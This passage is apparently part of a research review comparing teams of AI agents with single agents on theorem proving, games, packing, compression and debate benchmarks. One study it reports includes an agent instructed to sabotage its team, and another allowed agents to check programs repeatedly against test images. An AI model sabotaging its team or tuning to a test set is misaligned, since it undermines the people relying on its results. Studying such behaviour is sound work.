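AlphaProof Nexus works best in fields such as combinatorics and number theory, where Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains most of the definitions an agent needs. In other fields, it may be easier to find a proof in ordinary language and then translate it into Lean.

*MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three parts. One searches for proofs in ordinary language, another translates them into Lean and returns any errors, and the third keeps a record of definitions, partial proofs and dead ends. Each part runs many specialised agents, which pass files to one another instead of conversations.

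The system solved 11 problems in two months, many of them with mathematicians' help. Two results in number theory count as formally verified. For several results about algorithms on polynomials, the proof checker Lean checked the new theorems but took the cited ones as assumptions. The system also found an error in a published analysis of polynomial multiplication, with a counterexample involving numbers around 10²⁰.

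One of the two verified results shows how much that label can leave out. The claim is that every whole number n from 0 upwards has the form

n = x(x + 1)/2 + y(3y + 1)/2 + z(5z + 1)/2

with x, y and z whole numbers that are not negative. For example, 8 = 6 + 2 + 0. The search used 137 agents, and the translation ran to more than 3,500 lines of Lean. A reviewing agent found that the first translation had assumed too much of the computer calculation as an axiom. The final version still assumes two things: a classical theorem about quadratic forms, and the result of a large calculation that ran outside Lean. Someone who wants to trust the proof therefore has to trust that calculation as well.

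Cao and colleagues evaluate their system through case studies, so it is unclear whether a single agent with the same tools would have solved fewer problems.

Turing Agent starts from an existing proof and uses one kind of agent to translate the theorem and another to translate the proof. A shared pool holds useful lemmas and the causes of failed attempts. Because checking the meaning of every intermediate claim would take too much work, the agents request a review only when they introduce a new concept or are unsure about an assumption.

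Chen and colleagues compared Turing Agent with Claude Code and Codex, two general-purpose coding agents, using the same underlying models. Turing Agent was much better at translating theorems, beating Claude Code by 17 percentage points with GLM-5.3 and by 32 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On 248 proofs whose statements were already in Lean, the two agents performed about the same. Turing Agent led by 2 points with GLM-5.3 and trailed by 4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The extra structure seems to help most with translation, which Lean can't check. But Chen and colleagues don't report token use or dollar costs, and Turing Agent may simply have used more computation.

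They also used it on results that OpenAI had released in October without complete Lean proofs, and completed the proofs for three of them. The hardest concerns random logic formulas. If random conditions on n true-or-false variables are added one at a time, eventually no assignment satisfies them all. By the theorem, the variance of the number of conditions needed to reach that point grows no faster than n, whereas the earlier bound was of order n log n. Turing Agent proved 108 intermediate claims for this result. Another of the three is much less impressive, because OpenAI had already formalised its central theorem and the main task was to connect two ways of writing the same formulas.

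The agents didn't always follow the original proofs. For instance, where a proof needs a number C at least as large as both A and B, a mathematician would take the larger of the two, but an agent may use A + B + 1, which Lean's arithmetic tactics handle more easily. The agents also proved lemmas that the final argument never used.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood family, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes how the primes are distributed. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis since 1859.

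Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading all 17 million lines of code at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

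Nobody had to do that to know that the hypothesis was true. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib endorsed the proof, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes. Torres matches their checks to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
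2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it depend on a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check?

Williams notes that several proof-checking programs accepted the code, so it could be wrong only if all of them had unnoticed bugs.

The first question was fairly easy to answer because people had settled the wording in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had given a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib. In December 2025, Jason Rute had called for agreed targets of this kind in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), so that people could check what a claimed proof really proves. The endorsement covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's code also proves a more general version.

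The proof has been formally verified, but mathematicians do not yet understand it well. Most already believed the hypothesis, and hoped above all that a proof would reveal new ideas. Williams writes that the proof is too long, broad and rough for anyone to tell whether it does. Torres cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that extracting the ideas will take years. Five days after the release, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still had no complete explanation for human readers.

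Alpöge's note outlines the argument, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the outline at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The argument adapts Stepanov's proof of a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. That proof relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude replaced multiplicity with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, it proposed a chain of length √X. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof a great deal.

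In the same passages, Alpöge describes having the idea of combining two techniques from a simpler problem and guiding the work to the right setting, but writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge refers throughout to "Claude and I" and doesn't say how many copies of Claude ran, how the work was divided or whether the copies exchanged results. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report describing months of repeated, expert-guided work, in contrast to OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. These accounts show that a mathematician steered the search, but the proof can't be counted as a success for either a team of agents or a single agent.

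## Communicating teams against independent agents at equal budget

Letting agents share their work brought little benefit in the AlphaProof Nexus tests. It helped much more when Park and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on computer games, a packing problem and a compression task. Their teams solved one game that independent agents never solved and beat the best known results on the packing and compression tasks.

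### How the agents communicate

All agents on a team run the same model with the same instructions, and none manages the others. They share one container, an isolated computer environment, but each has a private folder and its own context. They communicate through shared files. The main file is a log that agents add to but don't edit. Other files hold scores, or evidence against ideas that looked promising.

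At the start, each agent claims a numbered slot by creating a folder. The operating system lets only one agent create each folder, so two agents can't claim the same slot. Each agent then writes down its planned approach and has to pick another if a lower-numbered agent has already chosen that one.

After that, the prompt tells agents to:

- score every attempt and record the result
- publish findings with enough evidence for others to reproduce them
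- spend part of their effort trying to refute the leading idea
- keep their own approach unless another clearly beats it on a measured result, their own is blocked or time is nearly up, and even then keep one real difference
- switch to a fundamentally different approach after three attempts without improvement
- never stop while time remains

The last two instructions could also help agents that work alone, which often quit early or keep refining one idea. Park and colleagues describe this prompt only for team members. Part of the teams' advantage may therefore come from better instructions rather than communication.

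### Results on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of grid-based games without instructions. An agent has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. Each game has six to ten levels, and the later ones depend on what the player learned earlier. On each level, an agent can use up to five times as many actions as the human baseline. Thinking and running code don't count as actions.

Park and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 25 public games, using 64 single agents, 20 teams of three and 20 teams of five for each game. A team solved a game if at least one member cleared every level. Each member played a separate copy of the game, so clearing a level did not advance teammates, but members could share the moves that had worked.

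| Share of games solved | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating team | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Same number of independent agents | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Twice as many independent agents | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| Independent agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

The teams wrote nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents, so the third row gives a comparison at roughly equal output. That row comes from applying the best@k formula to the solo results. The team of five still solved about twice as many games as the independent agents.

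The average hides large differences between games. No agent or team of five finished any of the other 21 games.

| Game | Solo successes in 64 trials | best@5 | team@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 6 | 39.9% | 100% |
| LP85 | 0 | 0% | 65% |
| AR25 | 1 | 7.8% | 20% |
| SB26 | 1 | 7.8% | 15% |

FT09 and LP85 account for 87% of the gain. The improvements on AR25 and SB26 could easily be luck. If teams were no better than five independent agents, they would still do this well over 20 trials about 7% of the time on AR25 and 20% on SB26.

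Luck can't plausibly explain the teams' result on LP85. Even if a single agent had the 4.6% chance of success that 64 failures still allow, a team no better than five independent agents would succeed 13 times in 20 only about once in 40,000 experiments. The cause could still be a difference between the set-ups other than communication. Teams had a longer prompt and a rule that an agent that got too far ahead had to stop playing until its teammates caught up, though it could keep thinking and exchanging notes. The rule probably made sharing more useful, because slower members could read the leader's findings before they had used up their own actions.

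The estimated 33 independent agents would match the team's average by solving different games. They would solve AR25 and SB26 about half the time, much more often than the team did, but in these trials they would never have solved LP85. The estimate also depends on two solo runs, the only ones that solved AR25 or SB26. Without those runs, no number of independent agents could have matched the team's average, because FT09 alone can contribute at most 4%.

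Park and colleagues calculate that the matching pools of 13 and 33 agents use 3.8 and 4.9 times as many output tokens as the teams. The totals they give for complete runs imply lower ratios, roughly 2.3 and 3.5, though the teams still use fewer tokens. They don't explain the difference, but they may have calculated their ratios from an earlier point in the runs.

Communication also helped on games that no agent finished. Teams of five got further than the best of five independent agents on 18 of the 25 games and not as far on the other seven. The largest gain was 4.3 levels, and the largest loss was 0.85 levels.

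The benchmark's official score rewards agents for using few actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and an agent needs a, the agent earns (h/a)², up to 1.15. An agent that uses twice as many actions as the baseline earns 0.25. The average member of a five-agent team scored 8.9%, and an agent working alone scored 3.8%. The higher score doesn't show that each member learned the game faster, because an agent can score well by repeating moves that a teammate discovered.

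Newer models have overtaken these results. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that every leading model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between calls. The adapter made a bigger difference than communication did for Sonnet 4.6, whose best team member averaged 13.6%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists a system that keeps what it learns from one game to the next and scored 63.1% on the public games in May.

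Park and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 because communication can't help much when a model already solves nearly everything. That is sensible for an experiment, but it means the games where teams help are those slightly too hard for the current model. A better model or better memory may soon make the team unnecessary.

### One agent with five times the budget

A team of five also has five times as many actions as one agent. Park and colleagues varied the budget on SB26 and LP85 to see whether the extra actions explain the gain.

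| Set-up | Actions per agent, relative to the usual limit | SB26 solved | LP85 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team of five | 1 | 15% | 65% |
| Five independent agents | 1 | 8% | 0% |
| One agent | 5 | 0% | 10% at most |
| Team of five | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

The first three set-ups have the same total number of actions, and the team does best. In the last, five agents share one agent's usual budget of five times the human baseline, so each has only as many actions as a person needed. This team solved no levels past the first in LP85 or the third in SB26, and it did worse than a single agent with the same budget. The agents probably ran out of actions before they had learned anything worth sharing.

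The single agent with five times the budget never had a success rate above 10% at any level of LP85. This is puzzling because five independent agents with normal budgets reached 72% early in the game, which implies about 22% each. Extra actions shouldn't make an agent worse, so the number of trials may have been small, or the longer history may have confused the agent. Park and colleagues also chose these two games because communication helped there, so we can't tell from the table how often a team beats a longer solo run.

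### The packing problem

Polyominoes are shapes made of unit squares joined along their edges, like the pieces in Tetris. In this task, agents write a program that packs between 100 and 10,000 of them into as small a rectangle as possible. The program has two seconds for each of 70 hidden cases, and its score is the average share of the rectangle that the pieces fill. Agents can submit as often as they like and see the score each time.

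| Time limit | Model | Independent agents | Teams | Best independent score | Best team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 20 teams of three | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| 72 hours | Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 teams of four | 0.893 | 0.922 |
| 72 hours | Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 2 teams of four | 0.891 | 0.910 |

These scores come from the best run of each kind. That comparison is fair in the three-hour test, because both sides had 60 agents in total. In the 72-hour tests, it favoured the independent agents, because there were 12 of them and only eight agents in the teams, but the teams still won. Each team also had to share the same processors and memory that a single independent agent had to itself.

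However, the best result from 20 teams is a poor guide to how a typical team performs, which is what matters to someone who can run only one. The three-hour record, set by a smaller team, is higher than both 72-hour team results. Park and colleagues attribute this to the small number of long runs, which suggests that results vary a great deal between teams. A team of four Opus 4.6 agents in the CORAL system set the previous record of 0.894, but the best solo Opus run came within 0.001 of it, so a team does not automatically score much higher than a single agent.

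The logs of the record run show how ideas passed between agents. Agent a1 first placed pieces in rows, then along the upper outline of the pieces already in the box. Agent a2 put each piece in the lowest free position, as far left as possible. These methods stalled near 0.80 because they left enclosed gaps that later pieces couldn't fill. Agent a1 recognised the problem and proposed putting each piece where it touches the most occupied squares. For example, a single square scores 3 in a notch, where it touches occupied squares on three sides, but only 1 on a flat surface.

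Agent a1's version was slow, and the team's score barely moved for half an hour. Then a2 rebuilt the method from a1's message in the log, without reading a1's code, and made it faster, which raised the score to nearly 0.87. When a2 also had the program compare every orientation of each piece, the score passed 0.90. Next, a3 had the program count contact with the walls of the box as well, and further refinements brought the score to 0.945.

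The best independent agent had also tried maximising contact, but it never made the method work as well. Other teams considered comparing every orientation and had trouble fitting the search into two seconds. A single agent could therefore come up with the original idea. The team's advantage was that a second agent could take over the idea when the first one got stuck. This is one successful run, reconstructed by Park and colleagues with help from Claude Opus 5, so it can't show how often such a handover works.

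### The compression task

In the last main experiment, agents had 96 hours to write the smallest program they could that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. The program had to classify at least 99.4% of 10,000 test images correctly, and its size included both the code and the numbers learned in training. All the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

The team of four produced a program of 1,957 bytes. The best program from four independent agents was 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution that Park and colleagues knew of was 2,461 bytes.

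The four team members started with different kinds of model. Agent a1 then found a design that reuses one set of image filters nine times instead of storing nine different sets. The design took 5,329 bytes, and the other three agents adopted it within ten minutes. From then on, they worked on different parts of it.

Agent a3 worked on the last layer, which turns 128 measurements of the image into a score for each digit. It replaced most of the measurements with a few weighted sums and passed a handful through unchanged, which brought the program down to 3,120 bytes. Agent a4 developed this further and reached 2,790 bytes. Later, a2 reduced the number of sums to six, but the program grew because the new numbers were less repetitive and compressed badly. It fixed this by allowing only the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, multiplied by a scale factor for each sum, and got to 1,983 bytes.

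Meanwhile, a1 had shrunk a different part of the model, but its version was 1,993 bytes and the team's best was already 1,970. Combining that version with a2's last layer reduced the model to 1,959 bytes, and a2 saved the final two bytes by reordering the stored numbers.

This experiment has only one team run, so it can't show how reliably a team would beat four independent agents. The human result is also a fairly weak baseline. Park and colleagues produced the 2,461-byte version themselves by retraining and compressing an open-source model from 2024, whose creator had not been competing on this exact measure.

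A smaller weakness is that agents could check their programs against the test images repeatedly, though they saw only the overall accuracy. The winning program got 9,941 images right, one more than it needed. After enough checks, some programs will pass by luck, so this one may fall slightly short of 99.4% on new images. The independent agents could also check their programs repeatedly.

### Verified progress sharing

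Park and colleagues explain their results with what they call verified progress sharing. When an agent makes an improvement and a score confirms it, all the others can continue from there. Suppose a task takes m steps, and agent i needs time X_ij to complete step j. The fastest of k independent agents finishes after

T_best = the smallest of the k sums X_i1 + X_i2 + … + X_im

while a team that shares every step finishes after

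T_team = (smallest X_i1) + (smallest X_i2) + … + (smallest X_im)

For example, one agent might need one hour for the first step and five for the second, while another needs four hours for the first and two for the second. Each would take six hours alone, but together they finish in three because the first agent solves step one and the second solves step two.

The advantage grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, each of which takes an agent an hour on average, with success equally likely at any moment. A team of five has a 99.5% probability of completing the task within four hours. The probability that at least one of five independent agents completes it in that time is only 4%.

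This assumes that the team members keep searching in different ways. If they copy one another until only two searches are effectively separate, the probability falls from 99.5% to 28%. If all five do the same thing, it is 0.8%, and the team would do better not to communicate. The slots and the rule that an agent must keep one real difference when it adopts another's approach are meant to keep the searches different.

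The model also assumes that passing on a step uses none of the budget and that agents can tell when a step is complete. Neither is quite true in practice, as a2's work on a1's packing idea shows. But the model fits the LP85 results, where five independent agents often cleared the early levels and never got past the middle of the game, while 90% of teams cleared the first five levels.

It also offers an explanation for the AlphaProof Nexus results. Because Lean doesn't measure partial progress, the finished proof is the only step that counts as verified. With only one such step, the two formulas give the same time, so communication has no advantage.

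### What communication costs

Teams usually start more slowly. On ARC-AGI-3, independent agents were ahead until each agent had written about 400,000 output tokens. On the compression task, the team trailed for about the first hour and 100,000 tokens (roughly 25,000 per agent). In the best packing runs, the team took a clear lead after 1.6 hours in the short test and after two and four hours in the long ones. The time and tokens a team needs to pull ahead therefore vary widely between tasks, which makes it hard to predict whether a given budget is large enough.

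If every agent writes to every other, the number of messages grows roughly with the square of the team size, so five agents send 20 messages per round and ten send 90. *Inside an Agent Team*, a study of 1,902 coding runs, found that direct messages grew almost this fast, partly because agents begin by introducing themselves. In the largest teams, the growth levelled off as agents switched to messages for the whole group. With a shared log like the one Park and colleagues used, an agent has to write each message only once, but the others still have to read it.

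In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) gave agents a program they could run but not read, and asked them to write another that behaves the same way. Teams in which a lead agent divided the work among several workers scored higher than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. Because the study didn't compare the teams with several independent agents, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from teamwork and how much from extra computation.

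Samway and colleagues then let the agents message one another while they worked. Scores did not change noticeably with the two stronger models but fell by 4.4 to 7.1 points with the weakest. In the strongest model's teams, 84% of the messages went to the lead agent, which would have received each worker's report anyway.

Workers were most useful for exploring the hidden program before anyone wrote code. A lead that delegated only this exploration did as well as one that delegated everything, at half the cost. A strong lead with 16 explorers running a much weaker model came within 1.4 points of a team that used the strong model throughout, and cost 70% less. Adding explorers kept raising the score, while adding programmers and testers stopped helping beyond four. So communication helped these teams when it brought the lead new information about the problem.

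### Tasks without a reliable score

Park and colleagues also tried their method on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. One Sonnet 4.6 agent completed 52.5% of the tasks, and a team of two completed 60.7%. When two agents worked independently, at least one succeeded on 62.4% of the tasks, so communication brought no gain.

This is probably because the official grader runs only after the agents have finished. Some tasks come with tests that agents can use while they work, but these can be incomplete. In one task, the agent has to find the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, but the test checks only whether the answer is an eigenvalue. An agent that passes this test may still share a wrong answer with its teammate.

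The 1.7-point difference amounts to one or two tasks, and there were only two team runs and four solo runs. The comparison also favours the independent agents, because the grader picks the better of their two results afterwards. Someone without a grader would have to choose blindly and would get a correct result 52.5% of the time, whereas the team's single result is correct 60.7% of the time. So a team may be the better choice when nobody can check the answers, even though it scores lower than best@2.

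### A test on twelve other tasks

The closest thing to a replication comes from Wang and colleagues, who made the same comparison with different tasks, models and agent software. Their team members shared a forum but didn't have to read it, post to it or start with different approaches. With the small model Qwen3.8-27B, an average team of ten beat the best of ten independent agents on eight of twelve tasks. Across team sizes from two to nine, teams won in 48 of 65 comparisons. The table shows three of the eight wins and three of the four losses.

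| Task | Best of ten independent agents | One team of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in a Lean project, % filled | 12.2 | 23.2 |
| Speeding up one layer of a language model, runs per millisecond | 11.21 | 13.12 |
| Speeding up an image-recognition model, times faster | 5.65 | 6.74 |
| Locating the source of groundwater pollution, points | 79.9 | 76.5 |
| Balancing work between processors, score from 0 to 1 | 0.720 | 0.643 |
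| Generating text with one graphics-processor program, tokens per millisecond | 1.77 | 1.33 |

These results mostly fit the idea that teams gain from sharing verified progress. The Lean task shows this best, because communication helped there but mostly didn't in AlphaProof Nexus. In the Lean task, every gap an agent fills raises the score, so the team can see its progress. On the text-generation task, almost every attempt scored zero, so the agents had little to share. The processor task gave agents no official score until the end. The pollution task is an exception, because its agents could check their score every two minutes and the average team still lost. Its results varied so much between runs that a single team could easily do worse than the best of ten independent agents.

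Teams and independent agents had equal time, but a team member used between 1.0 and 2.2 times as many tokens as an independent agent, depending on the task. Some of the teams' smaller wins might disappear if token use were equal.

With a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams helped less. On eight of the tasks, teams beat independent agents on three, tied on three and lost on two. A single agent already did well on several of these tasks, which left little room for improvement. On the Lean task, where the small model's teams had gained a lot, independent agents scored about one point higher than teams.

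Park and colleagues found that communication helped teams of five more than teams of three, but bigger teams are not always better. When Wang and colleagues compared ten separate teams of ten agents with a single team of 100, the smaller teams did better on all four tasks, by 8% to 30%. On two of those tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 independent agents.

The formula for the expected best score, μ + σ · a(N), helps explain this. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, independent agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the expected best of 100 agents is 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8, or about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the expected best of ten teams is 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5, or about 92. The measured bests were 81.5 and 95.1, respectively. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, so its expected score is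 its average.

Large teams may also agree too quickly. In one team of nine on the pollution task, six of the other eight agents resubmitted a teammate's new best solution within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. But the evidence on large teams is limited, with only one or two teams of 100 per task. Their forum had thousands of posts, and its index showed only the newest and the unread ones, so a better forum might have made a team of 100 more effective.

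Teams with a manager did worse than both forum teams and independent agents on all three tasks where Wang and colleagues tested them. In these teams, one agent replaced the forum, assigning tasks and collecting reports. Workers had to wait for this manager and could learn of one another's discoveries only through it. Danus also has a coordinator, but its workers can read one another's results directly, so the problem may be the lack of a shared store rather than the manager itself.

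## Where a single agent does as well or better

Park and colleagues' teams did best on tasks where a score confirmed each improvement. Most experiments on teams instead use questions with one short answer and no score along the way. On these, a single agent, or a vote among agents that never communicate, usually does as well as a team and costs less.

### Debate and voting

Multi-agent debate is one of the most studied forms of teamwork between agents. The agents read one another's answers and revise their own, and after a few rounds a vote or a judge agent decides the result. Debate is meant to help agents notice one another's mistakes.

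Many early studies compared debate only with a model that answers straight away. Zhang and colleagues re-tested five debate methods against two stronger baselines. In the first, a single agent thinks step by step. In the second, called self-consistency, the agent does this several times and the most common answer is used. Each debate method did significantly better than a single step-by-step answer in at most 20% of the 36 combinations of four models and nine benchmarks.

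The choice of baseline largely explains the earlier enthusiasm. When GPT-4o-mini took MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the five debate methods scored between 67.9% and 80.4%. That was better than the 65.3% the model scored when it answered straight away, but worse than one step-by-step answer (80.7%) or self-consistency (82.1%). Debate did beat a single agent in some cases. On a set of programming exercises, the AgentVerse method solved 85.6%, compared with 78.1% for one step-by-step attempt.

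Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured how much of the benefit comes from voting and how much from the debate itself. They had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven benchmarks and took a vote before and after the debate.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five agents, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
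| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting without debate did best on average and used the least computation, but the effect of debate varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, the Qwen agents' vote was right 99% of the time before the debate and 67% after five rounds. On common-sense questions, two rounds of debate raised the Qwen agents' score from 83.0% to 85.7%.

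### Why debate adds so little

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model of belief. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. When the agent reads another agent's answer, it adds one to that answer's count. Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads five answers that are each right with probability 60%. On average, this raises the counts to 6 and 4, so the agent's expected chance of being right is still 60%. Choi and colleagues prove that this expected chance stays the same in every round.

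Debate also makes the agents' answers more alike, which makes voting less useful. If five agents independently answer a question with two options, and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If they instead debate until they all agree, and their average accuracy stays the same, the shared answer is right only 60% of the time because there are no longer independent answers to combine.

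The model assumes that agents count answers and ignore arguments, so it rules out in advance the benefit that debate is supposed to have. A correct argument may well persuade more agents than a wrong one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi allows for this. Let a be the chance that a wrong agent corrects itself in a round, and b the chance that a right agent switches to a wrong answer. If both stay constant, accuracy moves towards

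a / (a + b)

With a = 20% and b = 10%, this is 67%. Agents that start at 50% accuracy therefore improve, while those that start at 80% get worse, even though good arguments are twice as persuasive as bad ones.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ask how many independent agents a debating team is really worth. If ρ measures how strongly the agents' answers agree, from 0 to 1, then N agents are worth

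N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

If the correlation between agents (ρ) is 0.5, thirty agents are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and a team of any size is equivalent to at most two. In tests on mathematical word problems, thirty agents that only reconsidered their own answers kept as much variety as about six independent agents, while thirty that debated kept as much as about 1.8. On difficult multiple-choice questions, thirty debaters had no more variety than one agent, mainly because the copies agreed almost completely before the debate began. Only mixing models from different families clearly raised the limit.

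As a placebo, the study also had some agents read answers to unrelated questions instead of their teammates' answers. On the word problems, these agents improved about as much as agents that reread their own answer, and real debate made a difference of at most three percentage points. Most of the apparent benefit of debate therefore came from a second look at the question. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so agents that can follow a long argument may benefit more from reading one another's work.

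### When one member knows more than the others

A team can get an answer wrong even when one of its agents knows it. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four agents on exercises that psychologists use to study human groups. In one exercise, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent received NASA's assessment of every item.

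The teams' rankings had 79% more error than the expert's own ranking. Telling the others who the expert was did not help, as the teams then had 82% more error. The transcripts suggest that the teams lost accuracy by compromising. Non-experts tended to propose a position between the expert's and their own, and teams that did this more often had larger errors. For example, if the expert ranks an item first and three others rank it fifth, the average position is fourth. Error also grew as teams went from two to four to eight agents. But compromising also kept an agent instructed to sabotage the team from doing much damage.

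Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different, mostly stronger models on five benchmarks, and report that the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of an ideal selector, which picks a member with the right answer whenever there is one. Nobody could build such a selector without knowing the answers, so the shortfall is less damaging to the case for teams than it sounds. On four benchmarks, the teams scored within two percentage points of the best single model, a difference that means little with 100 questions per benchmark. On the fifth, a set of mathematics problems, the teams scored 63% and the best single model scored 73.5%.

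When Pappu and colleagues told the teams which member was strongest on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. A real team would not have this information. On research problems, however, a team can sometimes use a proof checker or scoring program, which is even better than knowing the strongest member because the team can keep whatever passes without deciding whom to believe.

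### Comparisons with equal token budgets

Debate costs more than the number of agents suggests, because every agent reads the others' answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many independent answers the same tokens would buy. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and in each new round they read the latest answers of all the others. If r is the answer's share of the tokens in one prompt and answer, the number is

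K · T + (T − 1) · K · (K − 1) · r

For five agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, this gives 15 + 20 = 35. The team should therefore be compared with a vote over 35 independent answers, not five. A baseline that does as well as the team with less compute is enough to show that communication wasn't worthwhile, but showing that it was worthwhile requires a baseline that uses at least as much compute as the team.

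In an audit of nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a team beat one quick answer from a single agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could answer several times. Across the audit, teams scored on average 4.2 percentage points below baselines that used repeated answers or a matched budget. The audit includes several of the studies described here, so it is not separate evidence. In a new experiment on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, debate scored 1.5 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens.

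*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require linking several facts. The single agent and each team had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning towards an answer. The table shows average accuracy for four models on two benchmarks.

| Design | 1,000 thinking tokens | 10,000 thinking tokens |
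|---|---|---|
| One agent | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Workers that each take one step in turn | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Workers on separate subtasks | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Workers with different roles | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Separate answers and a judge | 33.3% | 42.0% |

The single agent clearly led with the smaller budget, but three of the team designs almost caught up when the budget was larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, scored about three points higher with debate than alone on the harder benchmark. The single agent tended to stop well before its limit, so it usually used less of the budget than the teams did.

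Tran and Kiela's explanation, like Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's theorem about messages, assumes that an agent makes perfect use of its context. A single agent that did so should never do worse than a team, but real agents fall short of this. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random words, a team of workers that each took one step in turn did better than the single agent. This matters for research because long runs clutter an agent's context.

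A team whose members all run the same model may not need separate agents. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), a single agent that played every role in turn within one conversation performed as well as the original teams. It also cost less, because the model could reuse its stored processing of the earlier text. This approach works only when one model can play every role, and it loses the speed of working in parallel.

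Dividing the work can still help when an agent overlooks things, but having one agent repeat the work can be better. In *The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026), agents checked credit memos against six requirements. A team of three agents, each checking two requirements, caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of one class of defects than a single agent checking all six. But a single agent that checked each memo three times and reported anything it flagged at least once balanced missed defects and false alarms better than the team did, on both Claude models in the study.

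### Which tasks gain from a team

The broadest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested a single agent and four kinds of team on tasks that require many actions, using nine models and six benchmarks. Every design had the same tools, instructions and total budget. The table shows average success for the single agent and for a team in which a coordinator assigns the work.

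| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

Financial analysis is easy to split among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another reads official filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. Crafting an object is harder to split because its few steps have a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the ingredients and craft. The coordinator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, but only the third did useful work.

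Much of the loss may come from the small token budget. Each attempt had an average of about 4,800 tokens. A single agent spread them over about 7 turns, or roughly 670 tokens per turn, while a team with a coordinator spread them over about 28, or roughly 170 per turn. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents have too few tokens to reason with once a team grows beyond three or four members, but this depends on the budget being fixed and small. By contrast, OpenAI's agents wrote about 13 million tokens each in the Navier–Stokes run.

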